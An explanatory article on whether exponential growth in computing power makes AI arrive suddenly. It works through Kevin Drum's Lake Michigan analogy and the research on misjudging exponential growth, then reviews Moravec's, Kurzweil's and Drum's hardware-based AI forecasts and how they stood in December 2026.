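# Does steady exponential growth in computing power make AI arrive suddenly?

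## The Lake Michigan example and the arithmetic of doubling

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will match or exceed people at most mental work. Many start from computing power in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a computer carries out each second. Computing power has grown roughly exponentially since the first programmable computers, doubling at fairly regular intervals. A quantity that grows this way can stay negligible for decades and then pass a fixed mark within a few years. Some writers infer that decades of weak AI are no evidence that strong AI is far off. This inference goes back to hardware forecasts of the 1970s and depends on disputed assumptions about computers, brains and intelligence.

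Its best-known form is a thought experiment by the American journalist Kevin Drum, published in *Mother Jones* in May 2013. It is 1940, and Lake Michigan is empty. Someone pours in one fluid ounce of water, then every eighteen months adds twice as much as the time before. The forum post *Kevin Drum's Article about AI and Technology* reproduces Drum's running totals. By 1950 the lake holds about a gallon, and by 1970 about 16,000 gallons, enough for a suburban swimming pool. In 2000 there is perhaps a sheen on the bed. In 2010, after seventy years, there are a few inches of water here and there. Ten years later the water is 40 feet deep, and by 2025 the lake is full.

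Jed, a contributor to a mailing list, copied out Drum's reasons for these numbers. Drum started in 1940 because the first programmable computer dates from about then. He took the 18 months from Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles about that often. He chose Lake Michigan because its volume in fluid ounces is roughly equal to the computing power of a human brain in calculations per second. Wood (2013), in *Your Brain = Lake Michigan*, gives Drum's figure for the brain as 10 petaflops, or 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, though other estimates differ widely.

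The rising water stands for computers that kept improving without seeming any closer to thought. The Daily Beast's *The Robots Are Coming!* (2013) quotes a passage in which Drum wrote that computers had gone from a trillionth of a brain's power to a billionth, then a millionth, and now a thousandth. He added that even a thousandth is "a bit of a joke", not much more than a hamster has.

Drum's Lake Michigan example resembles an older illustration of doubling. In a companion post, Mother Jones' *Who Will Own Our Future Robot Overlords?* (2013), he credited the inventor Ray Kurzweil with the phrase "back half of the chessboard". The phrase alludes to a legend in which a man asks a king for one grain on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, and double the previous number on each square after that. Filling all 64 squares takes 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 grains, according to Teichman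 and Zamir (2022). If each grain were an ounce of water, the running total would overflow Lake Michigan on square 58.

### Working the sum

The lake holds about 4,930 cubic kilometres of water, or 1.7 × 10¹⁷ US fluid ounces. After n doublings the pourer has added 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ ounces, which equals 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. After 56 doublings the total is 1.4 × 10¹⁷ ounces, or 86% of the lake, and the next dose more than fills it. Fifty-seven intervals of 18 months make 85.5 years, so the lake is full in the middle of 2025, as Drum said. The depths below assume a flat bed at the lake's average depth of 85 metres.

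| Date | Doublings | Share of the lake | Depth of water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 20 | 1 part in 80 billion | 1 nanometre |
| 2000 | 40 | 1 part in 76,000 | 1 millimetre |
| 2009 | 46 | 0.08% | 7 centimetres |
| 2015 | 50 | 1.4% | 1.1 metres |
| mid-2019 | 53 | 11% | 9 metres |
| mid-2022 | 55 | 43% | 37 metres |
| 2024 | 56 | 86% | 73 metres |
| mid-2025 | 57 | full | 85 metres |

Because the doubling time, the period in which a quantity doubles, is the same in every row, there is a simple rule for how long the rest of the lake takes to fill. The full lake is the threshold, a fixed level that people notice when it is crossed. Growing from a fraction f of the threshold to the whole takes log₂(1/f) doublings. Starting from a thousandth, that is almost exactly ten doublings, which take 15 years at 18 months each.

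Going from a trillionth to a billionth also takes ten doublings and 15 years, as does every other thousandfold step in Drum's remark. Relative growth (the multiple of the starting level) is the same in each of these stretches, but 99.9% of the absolute growth (the amount of water added) comes in the final 15 years. Each dose is one ounce larger than all the earlier doses combined. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) applies the same property to AI and warns that society and policymakers risk underestimating how fast things will change.

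### How far the date moves

To use this arithmetic, a forecaster needs to know the size of the lake and the doubling time, and errors in the two have very different effects.

If the lake were ten times as large, filling it would take another log₂(10) doublings, about 3.3, which is only five years at 18 months each. Drum's own figures contain an error of this kind. A brain of 10¹⁶ calculations per second matches a lake of 10¹⁶ ounces, but the real lake is about 17 times larger. An error that large would ruin most calculations, but here the smaller lake would be full in mid-2019, only six years earlier than the real one.

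An error in the doubling time, by contrast, is multiplied by all 57 doublings. The lake fills in 2054 if the doubling time is 24 months instead of 18, and in 2111 if it is 36 months. Each extra month per doubling delays the filling by 57 months, about as much as making the lake ten times larger would.

That is the position of someone forecasting from 1940. Someone who measures the water in 2010 and finds about a thousandth of a lake has ten doublings to go. Doubling times of 18, 24 and 36 months then give 2025, 2030 and 2040. The spread is much narrower because the forecaster no longer has to assume a growth rate for the seventy years before 2010. The size of the lake now matters relatively more, since 3.3 extra doublings add a third to the remaining wait. How trustworthy a date is therefore depends a good deal on whether the forecaster measured the present level or extrapolated from the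 distant past.

### Why an exponential has no knee

On an ordinary chart, the amount of water in the lake looks flat until shortly before the end, then turns sharply upward. An exponential curve has no particular point where this turn occurs, though people often call it a knee or an elbow and ask whether a technology has reached it yet. Moving forward by a fixed time s always multiplies the amount of water by the same number, because 2^((t+s)/T) = 2^(s/T) × 2^(t/T), where T is the doubling time. Any two stretches of the curve of equal length therefore have the same shape once the vertical axis is rescaled to fit each one.

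In Drum's example, the pourer has enough water to fill a swimming pool by 1970. A chart from 1940 to 1970 with a full pool at the top shows a knee in the 1960s. The pool would have held only 16 gallons in 1955, so its owner, like the lake's, would have seen almost nothing for fifteen years and then a full pool fifteen years later. None of this is visible on the chart of the lake.

*Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) illustrates this with plots of exponential growth and hyperbolic growth, which is faster. Magnifying the part of the chart where the explosion seems to begin, still on linear axes, shows that the change from slow to fast is gradual. Any date for the change would be "strongly subjective and mathematically unjustified". On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, an exponential is a straight line with no bend.

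The apparent bend therefore comes from the axis and from the choice of threshold that sets its top. The process doesn't change at the threshold either. In a comment on the forum LessWrong written after 2025, Kotak remarked that the lake had now filled up and asked what comes next. Eighteen months after the lake fills, there are two lakes' worth of water, and eighteen months after that there are four.

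### How people misjudge doubling

Drum said people overlook all this because human brains think in straight lines. Psychologists have studied this since 1975, when Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published experiments in which people extended exponential series by intuition. Researchers now call the tendency to underestimate such growth exponential growth bias. Teichman and Zamir report that 90% of participants in the 1975 experiments gave estimates below half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it.

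Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, restate the 1975 result as a formula. If a series multiplies by exp(b) at each step, people continue it as if it multiplied by α·exp(βb). Here β is the share of the exponent they take into account, which for most participants was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. The other parameter, α, measures a general willingness to give large answers and is usually near 1. For example, if an index runs 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 from 1971 to 1975, the correct value for 1980 is 22,026. With α at 1, someone who reads the numbers would answer about 400, and someone who sees the graph would answer about 180.

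Wagenaar and Timmers report in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* that when participants projected one year at a time, they used the same multiplier at every step. They knew that growth compounds, so this is not quite straight-line thinking, but they compounded it at far too low a rate. In the lake example, a β of 0.20 would make each doubling look like 15% growth. A person with that bias who saw a thousandth of a lake in 2010 would expect four times as much water by 2025 and a full lake in about 2085.

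In March 2020, people guessed the number of coronavirus cases over the previous five days. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* describes their average guesses as practically linear. The participants underestimated the growth over that period by 45.7%.

Seeing more data points did not improve students' estimates. Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students in Leiden three, five or seven points from the same stretch of a curve. The students who saw seven points gave the lowest answers, about a third of what those with three points gave, perhaps because the steps between neighbouring points looked smaller. A long yearly record of computer speeds might therefore be a poor way to show where they are heading. Students did better when Timmers and Wagenaar inverted the series to show shrinking quantities, and the best quarter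 of them extrapolated correctly. The price of a calculation, which falls as computing power rises, would be one such quantity.

Counting in doublings, as Drum did, also seems to help. The experiment in *Intuition and exponential growth* concerned the spread of a disease, and the right answer to one question was close to a million. Among participants who read that cases grew by 26% a day, 90% showed the bias and the median answer was 15,000. Among those who read that cases doubled every three days, 67% showed it and the median was 256,000.

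People can also overestimate exponential growth. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, an experiment from the Covid-19 epidemic, participants underestimated growth most on linear axes and predicted it fairly accurately on logarithmic ones. But in *Is my visualization better than yours?* participants who saw logarithmic charts overestimated future growth. Logarithmic charts are the usual way to show computing power, so their readers won't necessarily underestimate its growth.

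People are even worse at judging the effect of a change in the growth rate. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, 94% of participants given growth rates and 87% of those given doubling times misjudged the effect of slowing the disease down. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* compared each person's answer with their own estimates for fast and slow growth. Two-thirds of the growth-rate group and three-quarters of the doubling-time group gave an effect smaller than the difference between those two estimates. People who misjudge when the lake will fill will probably also misjudge how much a longer doubling time delays it.

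These experiments give Drum only limited support. Participants were told to assume that growth would continue; the Leiden students had to say what value would follow "provided that the process goes on uninhibited". Given that assumption, the question has a right answer, and people miss it. Nobody has guaranteed that computing power will keep growing exponentially, so a person who expects slower growth may be biased or may simply doubt that the trend will continue.

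### Three meanings of "sudden"

The lake seems to fill suddenly because the crossing time, from when people first notice the water to when the lake is full, is short. The growth is as steady in 2024 as it was in 1941. If people notice the water when it fills 1% of the lake, the crossing takes 6.6 doublings, or ten years. If they notice only at 10%, it takes five years. Drum called the arrival of AI "fast" in this sense. In the same Mother Jones post, he expected the damage to employment to come so slowly that people would deny it for a long time.

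A discontinuity, by contrast, is a step that delivers many years of progress at once, measured against the earlier trend. If an engineer diverted a river into the lake in 2010 and filled it overnight, that step would deliver fifteen years of progress. Steady doubling gives no reason to expect such a step, and if one occurred, a forecast from the doubling time would be wrong. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) uses the word more loosely. It distinguishes acceleration, as in the growth of computations per second per dollar, from discontinuity, by which it means a turning point in human history. Steady growth could bring about such a turning point without any jump in the trend.

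The doubling time can also shrink as a quantity grows. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) models growth with the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, in which A is the growing quantity and dA/dt its rate of change. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Economists call this a knife-edge, because r has no reason to be exactly 1. When r is above 1, A mathematically reaches infinity at a finite date, which the paper calls singular growth. Growth falls between these two cases if A is the number of AI systems doing AI research and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of A. Then dA/dt is proportional to A log A and growth is doubly exponential, so the doubling time keeps shrinking but A stays finite at every date.

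Small changes in the doubling time add up quickly. If the first of the lake's last ten doublings took 18 months and each later one were 10% shorter than the one before, which corresponds to an r of about 1.15, all ten would take just under ten years instead of fifteen. In fifteen years the equation would give infinitely many doublings, compared with ten under constant growth. Drum's argument requires only a constant doubling time, which makes it more modest than theories of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement.

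### The argument in premises

Drum told a story and did not lay out a proof. Put as premises, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Computing power doubles at a constant interval and will go on doing so until it reaches the threshold.
2. The threshold is a fixed amount of computing power, about that of a human brain.
3. Ability follows computing power, so that machines with a brain's worth of it will soon do what brains do.
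4. Ability has a scale on which it can double, or on which a machine can have a thousandth of what a person has.
5. Present computers are at a small but known fraction of the threshold, such as a thousandth.
6. Therefore AI will remain unimpressive for most of the time and then match people within a few doublings.

Any of these may be false while the others hold. Growth that looks exponential may be the early part of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts the same way and then flattens. The brain's computing power may be the wrong threshold for AI. The hardware may also arrive before anyone knows what to do with it, and ConservativeHome's summary of the article quotes Drum's concession that "raw speed isn't everything".

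The link from computing power to ability has become more complicated since 2013. For a modern AI model, the relevant amount is usually its training compute, the total number of operations used to train it. Developers also improve algorithmic efficiency by finding methods that reach a given result with less compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date, and it can double faster than the hardware's computing power.

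The premise about a scale is easy to overlook because Drum's fractions describe computing power, while his joke is about ability. A hamster may have a thousandth of a brain's FLOP/s, but the question of whether it has a thousandth of a person's intelligence may have no answer. Most test scores are not known to form even an interval scale, on which one unit means the same amount everywhere. Even an interval scale would not justify such fractions, since Celsius is one and 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C.

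### What early silence proves

Drum drew two conclusions from the Lake Michigan example. The first is that people are mistaken when they say AI must be far off because nothing has happened yet. This requires only that his premises might well be true. The second is that AI is close, which requires that the premises actually be true.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how expecting even progress can affect a forecast. Suppose that somebody in 2010 gives a 30% chance to AI being near, ten doublings away, and a 70% chance to its being far, forty doublings away. The evidence is seventy years without a machine that anyone would call intelligent. This evidence is almost certain if AI is far, say 99%. A person who expects progress to show itself evenly will think it very unlikely if AI is near, say 10%. For that person, the chance that AI is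 near falls from 30% to 0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.99), or about 4%.

The Lake Michigan example suggests that the 10% figure should be more like 95%, because under steady doubling, seventy quiet years are just what one would see with ten doublings to go. The same formula now gives 29%, so Drum's argument brings the person nearly back to where they started. It cannot raise their estimate much further, since the formula would give only 30.2% even if silence were completely certain in the near case.

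The table of depths shows why. To someone on the shore, the lake looks empty in both 1970 and 2000, even though the amount of water has grown a millionfold in between and the lake is thirty years closer to being full.

The absence of AI so far does provide a little information of another kind, because it rules out thresholds that computers have already passed. Suppose a forecaster doesn't know where the threshold is and spreads the probability evenly over 100 doublings from 1940. After 46 doublings without AI, the chance that the threshold lies in the next ten has risen from 10% to 10 in 54, or 19%. But the chance of reaching it within the first 56 doublings has fallen from 56% to the same 19%, because the first 46 have been ruled out.

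Drum also treats existing machines as evidence that AI is near. In his Mother Jones post, he concedes that examples such as driverless cars and Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, look like "pretty weak tea", but he calls them mileposts: "They aren't demonstrations of how far away we are, but exactly the opposite." He could be right, but only if such machines are more likely to exist when AI is near than when it is far. If the chance of seeing them by 2013 was 60% in the near case and 30% in the far case, seeing them would raise the probability that AI is near from 30% to 46%. If quiz-playing computers would have existed even with AI forty doublings away, seeing them would hardly raise it at all. Choosing between these estimates requires knowing how much computing power human-level AI needs and how fast computers are approaching it, and the quiet decades give almost no information about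 either.

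## Forecasts from computer hardware, 1976 to 2017

Several people tried to estimate both figures long before Drum wrote about Lake Michigan. The most thorough was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who began working on the problem as a student at Stanford in the 1970s and revised his answer for more than thirty years. He estimated the brain's computing power from a small part of it that engineers could already imitate, then extended the hardware trend to find when a computer would match it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and later Drum predicted when AI would arrive in much the same way.

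### Moravec's first estimates

Moravec was programming a computer to see in stereo, but his laboratory's PDP-10 mainframe was far too slow to do it in real time. He built a general theory on this experience in two 1976 essays, *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* and *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. In the second, he estimated that the human visual system applies about 10,000 simple operations, such as picking out edges, to a million-point image every second. A carefully written PDP-10 program took 160 seconds to apply one. The machine was therefore 1.6 million times too slow, or somewhat over 100,000 times too slow if a program could skip nine-tenths of the work, as he allowed.

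Moravec compared AI to flight, where too weak an engine makes building an aircraft heartbreaking work but enough power will make even a shingle fly. He argued that researchers with fast machines could start with clumsy programs and improve them by experiment. He thought electronics could close the gap in ten years and that machines might equal people "perhaps by the next decade".

Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. A reply in McCarthy's computer files, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), contains two objections. The ideas of the time might fail to produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power, which was a thousand times what Moravec thought necessary. Alternatively, the computers of the time might be enough if somebody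 programmed them well. In either case, ability would not depend on hardware in the way Moravec's dates assumed.

Looking back, Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how those dates had moved.

| Forecast made | Brain's power, operations per second | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | a million linked microchips, for a few billion dollars | about 1984 |
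| late 1970s | 10¹² | a supercomputer, with a weapons laboratory's effort | about 2000 |
| mid-1980s | 10¹³ | a $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | a $1,000 personal computer | about 2030 |

Over 24 years, Moravec's forecast date moved 46 years later, mostly because he changed two assumptions. His estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, which adds 6.6 doublings, or ten years at 18 months each. The price he allowed for the machine fell from perhaps three billion dollars to a thousand, a factor of three million, which adds another 21.5 doublings, or 32 years. He had given up hope that anyone would pay for an AI project on the scale of the Apollo programme, and was waiting for the hardware to become cheap. Together the two changes account for 42 of the 46 years.

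### From the retina to the whole brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec gave the method its final form. He measured computer speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). An instruction is one elementary step of a program, very roughly comparable to a FLOP. The calculation has four steps.

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Each signals an edge or a movement at one point of the image, about ten times a second. That makes ten million detections a second.
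2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so a computer needs a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS, to match the retina.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching it therefore takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.
4. The price of computing keeps falling, and the forecast date is the year in which about $1,000 buys that much.

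The first two steps rest on Moravec's years of experience writing such programs. The third assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, and that programmers can imitate it as efficiently. He had little evidence for either assumption. In the 1980s, when he scaled up by number of neurons instead, his estimate was a tenth as large. A total of 100 million MIPS allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate one. His figure is for efficient programs that reproduce the combined behaviour of groups of about a thousand neurons.

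Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain's computing power to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth.

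However, nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and one-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible. *When Will AI Be Created?*, a 2013 essay in which Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered Drum, mentions a later program, Deep Junior, which played at Kasparov's level in 2003 with about 15,000 MIPS. By Moravec's reasoning, the efficiency of Kasparov's brain would have dropped from one-thirtieth to about one part in 6,700 within six years, when it was the software that had changed.

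The choice of $1,000 in the fourth step matters as much as the size of the brain. Moravec noted that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his target and would pass it within a decade. He thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. But the same paper described how a manufacturer could train programs on large computers at its factory, then copy them into any number of robots. If copies are cheap, an expensive computer can pay for itself by training a single program that millions of people use. AI companies later did this, spending far more than $20 million.

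Moravec reported that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. A typical AI program could use about 500 MIPS in 1998, which left 17.6 doublings to go. These would be complete in about 2016 at 12 months each, in 2024 at 18 months and in 2033 at 24 months. Moravec predicted that home computers would reach the required level "before 2030", which left room for growth to slow down again. He doubted engineers who said that chips were near their limits. Experts had given similar warnings in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across, and progress had then sped up.

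### Why AI stood still for thirty years

Moravec also had to explain why AI had achieved so little. He argued that the computers AI researchers used had hardly improved. General computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but in 1990 a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. Drum would later give a different explanation, that computers had improved steadily but from a level so low that nobody noticed.

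Researchers had used the gains to buy cheaper machines rather than faster ones. A machine of roughly that speed cost a few million dollars in the 1960s, $100,000 by the early 1980s, $10,000 by the mid-1980s, and $1,000 in 1990. Funding had shrunk, the number of research groups had grown, and many researchers still felt that the early machines should have been powerful enough. In Drum's lake analogy, this means that no water was added between 1960 and 1990, when the pouring resumed.

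One way to check this account is to look at fields whose researchers did have fast machines, such as chess, where computer companies lent their best hardware for the publicity. Chess programs' ratings rose steadily from about 800, a beginner's level, in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of moves they could explore grew ten-million-fold. Other AI programs also improved after 1990, when the computing power available to them began to double yearly. They began to transcribe continuous speech and steer vehicles over long distances. In 1996 a theorem-proving program settled a sixty-year-old conjecture in algebra after running for five weeks at 50 MIPS.

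The evidence fits Moravec's argument, but it doesn't separate the effect of hardware from other causes. Chess suits brute-force search unusually well, and the speech programs of the 1990s also learned from examples, unlike most earlier ones. In an exchange about the paper, Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress depended on the median researcher's computer or on the fastest one available to any researcher. If it depended on the median, a funder could speed up AI by firing nearly all the researchers and buying supercomputers for the few who remained. If it depended on the fastest, the slow machines on most researchers' desks explain much less of the delay.

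If Moravec was right, the decades of little apparent progress are even weaker evidence against AI than Drum supposed. Thirty years of failure with 1 MIPS computers show only that 1 MIPS was too little computing power, or that nobody knew how to use it.

### The flood

Moravec compared the advance of computers to water rising over a landscape of human skills. Arithmetic and rote memory were in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. The water had covered the lowlands half a century earlier and had now reached the foothills. At the present rate, he wrote, it would cover the peaks within another half-century, or by about 2048.

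The heights represent the computing power a machine needs to match people at each task, which has little to do with how hard people find it. Sight and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them well and without effort. People are bad at arithmetic, and a machine with very little computing power can beat them at it.

Drum's lake has one threshold, and nothing of interest happens before the water reaches it. Moravec's landscape has a threshold for every skill. Machines may overtake people at any one skill within a few years, while the flood as a whole takes a century, so how sudden AI seems to a person depends on their own skills, and by 1997 it had arrived for chess masters but not for plumbers. Moravec's picture also implies that machines would be far better than people at some things long before they equalled them at others, so "human-level AI" is a poor name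 for a single date.

### Kurzweil and the second half of the chessboard

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil counted about 32 doublings of computing power since the first computers of the 1940s. He compared them to the legend in which the number of grains doubles on each square of a chessboard, where 32 squares is half the board. The first half holds about 4.3 billion grains and the second half 4.3 billion times as many, so he expected the coming changes to be far larger than all those before. But the halfway point depends only on the number of squares, and an exponential curve has no knee where it suddenly turns upward. On a board of 100 squares, the second half would still have been decades away.

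Drum came across the image in *Race Against the Machine*, a short book by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee that impressed him in 2011. Frase (2011) replied in *The Perils of Extrapolation* that Drum had picked out the weakest part of the book, the belief that Moore's law would continue indefinitely.

Kurzweil's more distinctive claim was that the growth rate itself rises. In his account, the doubling time of computing power shrank from about three years in the early twentieth century to about one year at its end, because each generation of technology helps engineers build the next. Moravec's chart of machines from 1900 onwards also shows growth speeding up. A thousandfold gain in computing power per dollar took forty years before 1940, twenty years between 1940 and 1980, and about ten years at the pace of the 1990s.

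For growth to keep speeding up, new kinds of hardware must arrive on time and improve faster than the old. According to Crooked Timber's *Singularity review repost* (2012), Kurzweil expected devices based on quantum effects to replace integrated circuits, just as transistors had replaced vacuum tubes. The reviewer also cites Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, as observing that the industry had never planned more than two or three chip generations ahead. Engineers' inability to say what comes after that is therefore weak evidence that growth is about to stop, and no evidence that it will speed up.

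Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in the 1999 book and expected a personal computer to reach this by about 2020. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he forecast that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029. He also forecast a "singularity" in 2045, when machine intelligence would vastly exceed that of all people combined. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he expected machines to show the full range of human intellect, emotions and skills within a quarter of a century, or by about 2033. The journalist Eli Sanders later quoted him as saying 2029 again.

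### Drum's dates

In his 2013 article, Drum predicted that the necessary hardware would exist in 2025, when the lake in his analogy is full. The forum post *Kevin Drum's Article about AI and Technology* quotes his prediction that by 2040 computers the size of a softball would be at least as smart as people. He thus allowed fifteen years between the hardware and the intelligence.

In 2017 he published a new schedule in Mother Jones. It predicted visible progress towards AI around 2025, computers with about a tenth of the brain's power a decade later, and "full human-level AI" a decade after that. The new schedule moved the full lake from 2025 to 2045 and no longer left a gap between the arrival of the hardware and the arrival of human-level AI.

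The last step of this schedule implies much slower growth than before. Going from a tenth to the whole takes about 3.3 doublings, so if the step takes ten years, computing power doubles about every three years. Yet Drum wrote in the same article that computing power doubles every couple of years, and at that rate the step would take under seven years. At the 18-month doubling time of 2013, it would take five.

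He also wrote that a computer with the brain's raw power cost more than $100 million in 2017 and would probably cost less than $1 million in ten years. A hundredfold fall in ten years is a halving every 18 months, which is different again from the earlier rates. Mother Jones' *Human Power Computers Are Not Too Far Over the Horizon* (2018), another of Drum's posts, gives a sevenfold fall in the price of computing over four years, or a halving every 17 months.

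Hardware with the computing power of a whole brain existed in 2017, would be within a company's budget by 2027, and was not due until 2045. These claims can all be true only if they refer to different kinds of computer. The $100 million computer was among the largest in the world. If its price kept halving every 18 months, it would fall to $1,000 in about 2042, so the 2045 date may be for a home computer. Drum didn't say which kind his chart showed.

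The 2013 article has the same ambiguity. Drum put a whole brain at 10 petaflops. The article's figure of a thousandth of a brain roughly fits a graphics card costing about $1,000, which in 2013 could do between four and five teraflops. It cannot describe the largest computers of the time, since Japan's K computer had passed 10 petaflops in November 2011. Wood likewise read the article as a forecast that the average computer would equal a brain by 2025.

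In the 2018 post Drum finally defined an affordable machine as one that nearly any AI researcher who wanted it could have, even if it didn't fit on a desk. He thought this was important because tens of thousands of researchers would then work on the software, whereas only one or two hundred had the budget at the time. He now put the computing power needed at 30 petaflops, and expected affordable machines that fast in about a decade. He expected true AI to take two or three decades, because software was "almost certainly the gating item". His forecast again had AI arriving later than the hardware, a gap he had dropped a year earlier.

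Drum made his last and boldest forecast in January 2025, two months before he died. In *Sam Altman says superintelligence is near*, a post on the blog Jabberwocking, he stuck with 2033 as the year in which AI would surpass people. That was twelve years earlier than the date he gave in 2017 for AI to equal them, and he offered no hardware calculation for 2033.

### Drum's answers to two objections

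The 2017 article includes replies to sceptics, who often objected that computing power cannot keep doubling because chips will reach physical limits. In February 2017 the roboticist Rodney Brooks had declared Moore's law over after fifty years, though he thought its end would create new opportunities for chip designers.

Drum answered that designers would turn to specialised chips and run more processors in parallel. Google said one of its specialised chips was up to 30 times faster than an Intel processor at machine learning. The fastest computer of 2017 had over 10 million processing cores, and the brain also runs billions of slow parts in parallel. Drum expected better software to help too. He concluded that even if Moore's law stopped, total computing power would almost certainly keep growing for many years.

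The conclusion is reasonable, but it is too weak to support Drum's dates. A thirtyfold gain from specialised chips equals about five doublings, or seven years of growth at 18 months per doubling, and a designer can specialise a chip for the same task only once. Parallel machines get more power by using more chips, which doesn't make each chip cheaper. These measures show that growth can continue for a while after ordinary chips stop improving, but not that the doubling time will stay constant, which anyone extending the trend for thirty years has to assume. In a follow-up that October, Drum (2017) conceded that AI might hit "a brick wall in 2020", though he wouldn't bet on it.

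The other objection was that people had been predicting AI for decades and it had never arrived. Drum replied that the naive optimism died in the 1970s, when computer scientists realised that their mainframes had about a billionth of the brain's power. Since then, he wrote, the field had been "almost painfully realistic".

Moravec was there at the time and remembered it differently. He wrote in 1976 that his colleagues had played down the shortage of computing power, partly for fear of losing their funding. Although he took the shortage seriously, he still forecast human-level machines within about a decade. AI researchers in general have a better record. Muehlhauser cites a 1973 survey in which the most common answer to when computers would reach adult human intelligence was "more than 50 years".

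### Muehlhauser on what hardware cannot date

Muehlhauser's 2013 essay is the most careful early response to Drum. He mainly argues that AI needs software as well as hardware, and that nobody had a comparable trend for software. Even the writer Vernor Vinge, who had based a 1993 forecast on hardware, acknowledged ten years later that we might have enough hardware with the software problem still unsolved.

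Software sometimes improves faster than hardware. Muehlhauser cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. But he found very slow progress in other areas, and thought that AI might require basic mathematical insights, whose timing is hard to predict.

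Muehlhauser argued that extrapolating a trend can help predict AI, but only if the trend is regular enough to extend and reaches a level that reliably means AI has arrived. Chess ratings met only the first condition. In 1989 David Levy asked participants in the world computer chess championship when a program would beat the human champion. One gave the correct year, 1997, while thirteen guessed too early, 28 guessed too late, and one said never. People who extended the curve of chess ratings came very close. But the statistician I. J. Good had written in 1976 that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machines "within an ace" of ultra-intelligence, and programs reached that strength without bringing machines close to it. Computing power also fails the second condition, since a fast computer isn't AI without a suitable program.

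Muehlhauser also listed events that could change the pace, among them the end of Moore's law, a breakthrough in neuroscience, and a "Sputnik moment" that sets off a race between governments. He concluded that nobody should be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. That means giving at least a 30% chance to AI arriving after 2043, and at least 30% to its arriving before 2113. Drum's 2040 could still be someone's best guess, but they shouldn't be sure of it. In a later study for the Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser repeated more briefly that it is probably easier to predict how much computation a given sum will buy in twenty years than what machines will be able to do.

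### How the forecasts stand in December 2026

| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976: machines equal to people | 1980s | Missed |
| Moravec, 1991: robots with a reptile's senses and movement | about 2001 | Missed, although the hardware arrived |
| Moravec, 1998: 100 million MIPS in a home computer | before 2030 | Speed reached in 2025, memory far short |
| Moravec, 2008: general-purpose household robots | 2010 | Missed |
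| Kurzweil, 1999: 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in a personal computer | about 2020 | Missed |
| Drum, 2013: 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in an ordinary computer | 2025 | Missed by a factor of about 100 |
| Drum, 2017: a brain's power for under $1 million | about 2027 | Reached in the arithmetic used for AI |
| Drum, 2017: visible progress towards AI | about 2025 | Came a few years early |
| Kurzweil, 2005: a machine that passes for human in conversation | 2029 | Largely reached, short of his strictest test |
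| Moravec, 2008, and Drum, 2013: machines as capable as people | 2040 | Open |
| Drum, 2017: full human-level AI | 2045 | Open |

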